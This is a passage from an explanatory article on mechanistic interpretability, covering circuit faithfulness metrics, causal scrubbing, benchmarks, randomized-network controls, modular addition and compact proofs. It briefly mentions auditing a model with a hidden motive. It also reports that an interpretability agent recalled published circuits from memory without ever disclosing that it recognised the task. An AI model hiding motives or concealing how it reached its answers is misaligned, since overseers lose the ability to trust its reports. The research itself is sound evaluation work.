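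Researchers have begun to automate the interpretation of circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt that keep its structure but change its content. A latent that is active for Dallas but not for Oakland, for example, is unlikely to represent cities in general. *ADAG* groups a model's parts by which inputs drive them and which outputs they affect, and a language model describes each group. On a set of questions about state capitals, it produced 64 groups, including one labelled "Dallas Texas". But the circuit for these questions is among the best understood in any language model, so the result can't show how well the method would work on a behaviour that nobody has explained.

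The choice of tasks makes progress look faster than it is. Wang and colleagues picked theirs partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the same task in the same model because the answer is one token, the templates are easy to vary, and there are earlier results to compare with. These are good reasons for a single study, but when many studies choose tasks this way, the literature fills up with short prompts and one-word answers, an example of what Sharkey and colleagues call streetlight interpretability. Anthropic's researchers likewise focused on cases in which attention was not central. Success on such tasks is weak evidence of how often the methods would work on tasks chosen at random.

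A circuit can also match the model on average but not on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's lead is 3.56 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is far too low on one (1.0) and too high on the other (5.2). The circuit's average lead is 3.1, or 87% of the model's, the same share as for the indirect-object circuit. Averages are useful for finding what prompts have in common, but someone investigating why a model made a particular mistake needs a circuit that matches the model on that prompt.

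Attribution graphs have the opposite problem, because each one describes a single prompt and may not generalise. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Graphs are also hard to compare, because different latents can serve the same function in different contexts. The Anthropic team wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all 12. This feature splitting tended to get worse in larger dictionaries, so using a larger dictionary to explain each prompt more fully can make it harder to see what the prompts share.

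### AI agents as circuit researchers

If human time is the bottleneck, AI agents might take over whole investigations. Agents have already helped audit a model with a hidden motive, as described above. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent for circuit research from Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it a task, 20 prompts and a list of the parts in a published circuit, and asked it to work out what each part does, so it could skip the search for these parts and start with the fourth step.

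In each round, the agent reviewed its results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. It could read attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations on prompts it wrote itself. For the indirect-object task, for example, it replaced giving with talking, and people with companies, to see whether a head still behaved the same way. It averaged about 14 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped parts with similar descriptions.

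The team used GPT-5 to judge whether the descriptions matched those of human researchers for six circuits. The agent did fairly well, but no better than a single call to the same model with a fixed set of experimental results. The agent's own experiments may have added little, or the comparison may not have measured their value because it covered only the final descriptions.

A worse flaw in the comparison is that the model may have memorised the answers. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual heads and their functions from memory. During the investigation, it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For another circuit, it guessed a plausible algorithm without running an experiment. Because so few circuits have been studied in detail, a capable model can often guess well.

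To test whether the agent used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that memory alone did not produce the answers. Accuracy may have held up before then because the agent relied on memory or because it recognised the pattern despite the noise.

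The human answers used to grade agents aren't fully reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

The team therefore tried a check that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it copies. They scored each grouping by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and those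 of human experts between 0.02 and 0.21.

Swapping can test whether an agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether it has described them correctly. A group of name movers would get the same score even if the agent had labelled them "verb detectors". A stronger test would use an unpublished circuit and have the agent predict, before each experiment, how a given patch will change the answer. The agent could not rely much on memory, and a wrong label would lead to wrong predictions.

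## How to tell a true explanation from a plausible one

Proposed circuits and labels for latents are hypotheses, but Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated them as conclusions. A hypothesis has to predict what the network does, but a false one can also predict well if the experiment is too easy. Much of the work on validation is therefore finding harder experiments.

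### Three requirements for a circuit

Researchers usually judge circuits by three criteria from the study of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. A toy system from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how these criteria differ. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output always equals X, and either part alone would be enough to produce it.

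Let F(G) be the average score on the task when researchers ablate every part of the network outside G. M is the full network, C is the proposed circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without the parts in K.

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. A circuit containing only A passes perfectly, because the output still equals X when B is set to 0.
- **Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of parts in the circuit. The circuit containing only A fails. Without A the circuit has nothing left, but the full network still works through B.
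- **Minimality** requires that for every part v there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The circuit containing both A and B passes. Removing A does nothing while B is present, but it matters a great deal once B is gone.

Only the circuit with both parts meets all three requirements.

A circuit can look complete in random tests and still fail a targeted search for counterexamples. A full check of completeness would cover every subset of the circuit, which is too many to test, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested only a sample for its indirect-object circuit. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced only small mismatches between the circuit and the full model. A greedy search, which chose heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found sets whose removal produced a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's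 normal lead of 3.56 for the correct name.

Many later papers use an easier test under the same name: they ablate the circuit and check that the ability disappears. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did this for circuits of 20 neurons on 16 story-like prompts. In 14 cases, the circuit alone preserved at least 95% of the full model's effect on the target word, but removing the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11. For words such as "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the model could still largely make it without that circuit. This suggests that the model, like the toy system, has redundant routes to the same word.

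Most papers now report faithfulness as a ratio. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average of some score, such as the lead of the right answer, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The ratio is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network and 1 if it matches the full model.

When faithfulness is calculated from average leads, errors on different prompts can cancel out. In an invented example, the full model's lead is 3.5 on each of two prompts, the circuit's is 5.6 on one and 0.6 on the other, and the fully ablated network's is 0 on both. The circuit's average lead is 3.1, so its faithfulness is 89%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85%, so this one would pass. But the circuit misses the full model's lead by 2.1 on one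 prompt and 2.9 on the other, an average error of 2.5, or 71% of that lead. Reporting the average error as well would expose the problem.

### One circuit, many scores

The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
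- what value to put in place of the original activation
- whether to do so at every token position
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

They then rescored the indirect-object circuit. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of heads with averages at particular token positions. Ablating edges instead at those positions gave a median score well over 100%, even though this version best matched the original hypothesis. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Using values from a single other prompt instead of averages also lowered it, although for edges this difference was not statistically significant. The score rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages.

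The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. If the invented example had a third prompt, on which the model's lead was 0.1 and the circuit's was 1.0, dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's would give 101%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging would give 392%, because the third prompt would score 1,000%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

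Part of this variation arises because different ablations test the circuit on different tasks. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences with the same template keeps the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with zeros removes it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if the goal is only to learn how the model picks the right one. They also advise testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and reporting the worst-case result as well as the average.

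Later papers often repeat their experiments with another type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with averages instead of zeros because zero is not necessarily a neutral value for an activation. The choice made no difference in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied how a model learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. When the researchers ablated the heads they held responsible, the model went back to ordinary addition whether they used zeros, averages or values specific to each problem.

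Another response is to make a narrower claim. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* describes a refusal circuit that explains the difference between a normal run on a harmful prompt and a run with the refusal direction removed. The paper calls it a "reconstruction circuit" because it may not show how the model forms a refusal from the prompt.

Even when different ablations agree, the explanation may still be wrong. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that faithfulness and completeness measure only final performance, so a circuit can score well on both without matching the model's internal computation.

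### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information each activation carries. If a head is supposed to carry only one piece of information, any two inputs that agree on that piece are equivalent for that head. Researchers replace the head's activation with its value on a random equivalent input, and do the same throughout the network. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change.

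The indirect-object study contains a small version of this test. The team believed that the heads that detect the repeated name mainly pass on its position. When it replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same places, the model's preference for the correct name hardly changed. When it used outputs from sentences with a different position signal, that preference fell sharply, by at least 88% as much as when it patched the next group of heads in the circuit. Ablation alone would have shown that these heads matter, but not what they pass on.

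Full causal scrubbing treats every path through the network separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues say the method is often intractable. It is also very strict. Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse transformers, found that one of its conditions alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They used mean ablation instead, arguing that it seems unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. They concede that their circuits are far from perfectly faithful.

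Causal scrubbing also favours vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent allows no swaps, so it always passes, even though it explains nothing. A good result is strong evidence only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps that could have made the result worse.

Interchange interventions require a more definite hypothesis. They come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a more complicated system. Researchers write down the algorithm and specify which activations hold each of its variables. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding swap in the model, and compare the outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

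Suppose a model adds three numbers, a + b + c, and the hypothesis is that a certain activation stores a + b. Researchers run the model on 4 + 5 + 6 and copy that activation into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the model should add 9 and 3 and answer 12. But it would also answer 12 if the activation stored b + c, because 1 + 11 is 12 too. If they copy the activation from 4 + 5 + 7 instead, the model should answer 12 under the first hypothesis and 13 under the second. How well the test distinguishes hypotheses therefore depends on which inputs the researchers choose.

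In the toy system with two copies, interchange interventions reveal a mistake that measuring faithfulness does not. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B still predicts 0. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that high accuracy for one algorithm doesn't rule out an incompatible one.

### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

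Under many hypotheses, a model represents a variable in a direction or small subspace of an activation rather than in the whole vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains on swaps to learn the subspace for which the model's answers best match the algorithm's predictions. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that swapping a subspace can activate a normally dormant pathway, creating the illusion that the model uses that subspace to represent the variable.

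For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 on prompts about France and 1 on prompts about Italy, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both kinds of prompt, although a positive value would make the answer "Rome" more likely. The model uses other activations to identify the country. Copying the whole activation from an Italy prompt to a France prompt changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

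Now suppose the researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which is −0.71 in the French run and 0.71 in the Italian one. The swap adds (1, 1) to the French activation and produces (0, 1). Because the second number is now 1, the answer moves towards "Rome". The component predicts the country and swapping it changes the answer, but the model never used this direction to pass on the country. A search such as DAS would favour the direction anyway, because it rewards swaps that change the answer as predicted.

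Zhengxuan Wu, who helped develop DAS, and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitively correct explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and co-authors had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Their objection to the definition has some force. Unless a direction lines up exactly with what later layers read, it always has a part they read and a part they don't, so finding an unread part can't show that an explanation is false.

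The arithmetic above proves that a subspace patch can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use the subspace, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real models. The reply gives a reason not to dismiss every subspace with the suspicious structure, but a successful patch still isn't proof that the model normally uses it. Further experiments can help in particular cases. In the example, swapping the whole activation has no effect, and neither does swapping only the number that later layers read, so the patch's effect must come from the combination. Mistral's weekday circle looks better on this test, because replacing the whole vector also changed which day the model used.

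### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, released in 2023, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program outputs the share of characters that are "x" up to each position in a text. If a method for finding circuits works, it should recover the parts of the network that carry out the program.

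Even here, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. In the compiled network for counting x's, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing because the positions are the same. An earlier study counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but its three search methods used values from other prompts or approximated their effect, so they seemed to make mistakes. After Miller and colleagues removed this mismatch and adapted two of the methods to score edges directly, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

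Compiled networks also have weights unlike those of trained ones. To address this, InterpBench, a collection of test networks, uses new transformers trained to match compiled ones under interchange interventions, with a penalty if parts outside the intended circuit contribute. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), their weights and activations are close to those of ordinary transformers. The paper used 84 such circuits, with 163 labelled parts, to build a test for AI agents. An agent is less likely to know these circuits from its training data than the indirect-object circuit, which Claude could recite from memory.

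A planted circuit can be unrealistic even when the network's weights are realistic. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others fail, whereas InterpBench's penalty discourages components outside the planted circuit from contributing. Planting also works only for some programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) got eight usable networks from 30 programs. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. A method that fails on a planted circuit therefore has a fault, but success is weaker evidence that the method would work on circuits that a network learned by itself.

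The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines a planted indirect-object circuit with four open language models and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each prompt has fixed partner prompts for patching, so every method is tested on the same comparisons, and the final scores come from prompts that competitors can't see.

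For the language models, nobody knows the right circuit, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher the better a circuit does the task, even if the circuit outperforms the full model. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 if circuits of every size match the full model, including the effect of any parts that make it perform worse. CMD is the better score for explaining the model's behaviour. But if f is calculated from average leads, errors in opposite directions on different prompts can still cancel out, as in the invented example.

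A competition later in 2025 added new methods. The table shows scores for some of the standard methods on the indirect-object task, taken from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). For the planted circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above one outside it.

| Method for scoring edges | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, CMD (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (0 is best) |
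|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with values from the partner prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All the methods easily beat random scores, and averaging the gradients helps a lot on Qwen. But the methods rank differently on the planted circuit and the language models. Attribution patching with average values beats two of the other methods on the planted circuit but is the worst of the four on both language models. One reason may be that the benchmark calculates CMD with values from the partner prompt, which favours methods that use the same values. Finding the right edges is also a different goal from reproducing behaviour. *Circuit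 Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites earlier work in which circuits overlapped heavily but differed in faithfulness.

Good results on one model don't always carry over to another. A method that scores whole paths was among the best on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD on Qwen was 0.57, not far from random.

The benchmark also tests methods that look for a variable inside an activation. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best, while SAE latents did no better than the raw dimensions of the activation. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the kind of swap that the benchmark uses to score it. This result shows that DAS finds subspaces that control the answer, but the objection about dormant pathways applies to these subspaces too.

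### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain. The lesson is that a researcher who tests thousands of spots has to correct for the number of tests, though according to *Go Figure* (2025), people often misquote the study as evidence that brain scans are unreliable. The same correction is needed for neural networks. Someone who checks all 768 dimensions in each of 12 layers for a correlation with some concept makes 9,216 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 460 of them will look significant even if none of the dimensions is related to the concept.

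*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones and still found several directions in the activations that appeared to correlate with whether a film review was positive. A standard statistical correction would remove these findings, but it would not remove false positives in which a method clearly beats chance but does equally well on a network that has learned nothing, as happened with sparse autoencoders.

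The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomized versions of the network. If T is the score of the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, then

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that networks without the trained weights seldom score as well. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 randomized networks, and about 0.01 with 100. Both are far too large to remain significant after correcting for 9,216 separate tests. A researcher who wants to search that widely can instead compare the best score from the trained network with the best score from each randomized network.

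The control changes some familiar results. Probes for positive and negative reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomized versions of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized versions. The layers that failed this comparison may still contain the information. Words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review, and even random layers preserve some of that information.

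A third experiment shows why the size of an effect matters as well as its p-value. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the end of the network the difference was highly statistically significant. Training had added some geographic information to the model's activations, but much less than the probe's raw score suggests.

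A common control for circuits is a random set of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This rules out that any set of that size would work as well, but random sets are easy to outperform. In *Sparse Transformer*, for example, removing 11 random neurons left the probability of the target word almost unchanged. Random edge sets also can't show whether the search method would find an equally good circuit in a network with random weights. Testing that requires running the search on such a network too.

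Researchers should also check whether they get the same circuit from a different sample of prompts. In the 2025 competition, one team noticed that the estimated effect of some edges was positive in one sample and negative in another from the same task, so it drew many samples and kept only the edges whose sign stayed the same. Arad and colleagues report that the resulting circuits were among the closest to the full model on most tasks. But a circuit made of stable edges can still be poor. On the questions about colours, the method scored a CMD of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 8B, while simpler methods scored 0.16 or less.

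All of these controls take little compute compared with training a large model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests versions that need at most a single run of the model, such as randomizing one block of the network or rotating the activations at the layer under study. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and describes randomized networks as a low bar. An explanation that does better on the trained network than on randomized ones depends on something the network learned, but it may still be wrong, since the model may never use what a probe finds.

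## What would count as a complete account of a model's computation

A circuit can be complete for its task and still leave nearly all of the model unexplained. If the 26 attention heads in the indirect-object circuit passed every completeness test, we would know how GPT-2 small picks "Mary", but not how it finishes "The capital of France is". A complete account would explain everything the model computes. Researchers couldn't build one just by collecting circuits, because they would first need a list of everything the model can do, and nobody has one.

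Researchers also don't agree on what a complete account has to achieve. The table compares five standards. An account can meet any one of them trivially, so none is enough by itself.

| Standard | What someone has to produce | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | correct forecasts of behaviour on any input | run a copy of the model |
| Rebuilding | a network with hand-set weights that does the same thing | use a different method that gives the same answers |
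| Compression | a shorter description that loses no performance | shrink the file with software |
| Proof | a guarantee that covers all inputs | test every input |
| Enumeration | a list of every mechanism that could cause harm | put every weight on the list |

Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires predictions to come from knowledge of the network's mechanisms, which rules out the trivial way to pass the first standard. But correct predictions are weak evidence of such knowledge if the network does its task perfectly. Anyone who can add can predict the answers of a network that always adds correctly, without knowing how it works.

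### Addition on a clock face

The best-known nearly complete account is of a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With modulus 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add with modulus 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised these pairs and only much later learned to answer the others.

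Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained model works as follows:

1. For each of a few frequencies k, it turns the number a into a point on a circle, (cos(2πka/113), sin(2πka/113)), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into the point for a + b. This relies on identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y.
3. The last matrices give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies.

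When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. The same algorithm with modulus 7 is small enough to work out in full. For 5 + 4, the score of c is the sum of cos(2πk(9 − c)/7) over the frequencies k.

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
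| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer, 2, scores highest even with k = 1 alone, but its neighbours score only 0.38 lower. With modulus 113, a single frequency would give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Adding frequencies widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at others.

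The trained transformer relied on five frequencies. Removing any of them from the output scores made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also compressed the matrix that maps the neurons to the scores. They approximated its 57,856 entries with ten known waves, whose strengths take 5,120 numbers to specify. The remaining error had a norm less than 0.55% of the original matrix's.

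### What this account left unexplained

The paper's abstract describes the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but some of the network's activity doesn't fit it. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with one frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but the other 79 neurons kept their original activations.

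Replacing the model's scores with the five cosines improved its predictions, which is good evidence that the model's accuracy comes from the cosines. The improvement also means that the algorithm based on them differs from what the network computes, so a complete account would have to include the parts of the network that make its predictions slightly worse.

The largest gap was in the MLP. Step 2 requires multiplying cosines, but a ReLU neuron can't directly multiply two numbers. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contain the required products, but not how the neurons produce them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for a similar network, with modulus 59 and heads that always give both numbers equal attention.

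In that network, the attention heads average the two points on the circle, which produces a wave with half the frequency needed. The MLP has to double it. Let s = πk(a + b)/59. Leaving aside a scaling factor, a neuron with phase φᵢ computes ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) and adds the result to the score of c with a weight proportional to cos(2πkc/59 + 2φᵢ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral from −π to π:

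∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(2πkc/59 + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The area under this curve is exactly the score that the algorithm needs, and each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of that area. For the four frequencies in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true area by 3% to 5%.

The network's scores fitted a formula without the scaling factor better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Averaging the two points would multiply the scores by this factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of numbers, so the network should perform poorly on those pairs. Yip and colleagues traced the mismatch to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which compensates where the main wave is weakest. An account that treats the second wave as noise therefore leaves out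 part of the algorithm.

An account of how a trained network works also does not explain how it came to work that way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training two-layer networks from random weights selects the frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce a different mechanism, so even a perfect account of one network might not apply to another.

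### Rebuilding curve detectors by hand

If researchers understand an algorithm, they should be able to write it into a new network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Olah set the weights of the replacement neurons without looking at the original values, so copying could not explain a match. The original and replacement neurons had similar activations when shown artificial curves of many sizes and orientations.

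However, the hand-built neurons were not robust to changes in colour and texture. Artificial curves mainly test the part of the behaviour that the team had explained, while the original neurons also have to find curves in photographs of fur and foliage. The hand-built neurons show that the team's algorithm can detect curves, but they don't show that the original neurons compute nothing else.

### Proofs, and what they cost

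Unlike a set of test images, a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention the models give it by about 3.4, so 62 gets about 12 times as much as 60. The head then copies what it attends to. To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and proved mathematically that the bound holds. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations its program needs.

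| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tests every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also how little some parts vary between inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes much less work because it checks fewer cases. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers taken from the original, it must also be right on the original. The last two rows show how understanding more about the model can improve the guarantee. Using one more fact about the model doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same amount of work. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees also tended to be better for models that fitted the simplified mechanism more closely.

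But the shorter proofs guarantee far less than the models achieve. Researchers have to assume the most damaging values for every part an explanation leaves out, whereas an ordinary ablation uses zeros or averages. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, each error was small. But the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

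Later work by Yip and colleagues met the same obstacle. They proved a limit on the error of their integral without trying every pair of numbers, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the MLP. Their proof guarantees an error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, when the real error is 3% to 5%. They had no computationally efficient way to show how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. That seems reasonable for small networks, where a loose guarantee still shows what the explanation is missing.

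### Scoring an explanation by the surprise it removes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs unworkable for large networks. Its 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a less strict alternative. Researchers assume that whatever they haven't explained has no structure, rather than assuming the worst about it. They then make a best guess and revise it if somebody finds a pattern. Mathematicians similarly estimate that a tenth of π's digits are zeros by treating the digits as random, though nobody has proved it. ARC applied the method to the transformers that find the largest number, and its estimates came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs did.

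To decide how good such an explanation is, ARC counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although its wiring looks random.

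| Explanation | Its own surprise | What remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes the result much less surprising. Noticing the pattern in the NOT gates barely reduces the total surprise, because it adds almost as much surprise as it removes. The last explanation removes all the remaining surprise, since either a statement or its negation must be true.

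Under surprise accounting, an explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection, in bits, that went into producing the behaviour. ARC's researcher had built the circuit by reversing a random half, so he knew no further pattern was likely. Researchers don't know the exact amount of selection in a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. By this standard, a lookup table can be a complete explanation of memorised facts if no pattern in them allows a shorter one.

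### A network with 432 weights

Few networks pass this test so far. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks for simple tasks, with 8 to 1,408 weights each. ARC has studied three that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three has ten weights and takes only two numbers as input, so its task is to find the smaller one. ARC understands it well enough to write a perfect version by hand. After reading a and then b, the perfect version's two neurons hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). For 5 and 3, these are 0 and 2, and the positive second value means the second number is smaller. The trained network errs on about one in 13,000 pairs because some of its coefficients are only nearly equal. ARC considers this network fully understood because the total surprise of its explanation is about 40 bits, which plausibly matches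 the selection that training applied.

ARC more or less understands the next network, which has 32 weights. It has not managed to explain the third, which has 432 weights and 16 neurons and is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten numbers. ARC found that five of the neurons roughly track the maximum of part of the list. This is useful because, once the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second largest, as 7 is when 9 is left out of 3, 9 and 7.

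The team extended this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, and the team couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to any of them. This is the clearest case of rebuilding without explaining, because the researchers still don't know how the trained network does the task, even though they have found a better way to do it.

ARC's challenge for this network is to work out its accuracy from the weights as precisely as random testing could with the same compute. Testing 10,000 random lists gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard matching random testing as a major breakthrough, and full understanding as harder still. This matters in practice because of rare failures. A test of 10,000 lists would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion lists, but reasoning from the weights might reveal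 it.

### A list of everything dangerous

Safety might not require a complete account. A narrower aim, called enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features or mechanisms and confirm that none is dangerous. Researchers would not have to understand how the model closes quotation marks, as long as they could tell that the mechanism that does it is harmless.

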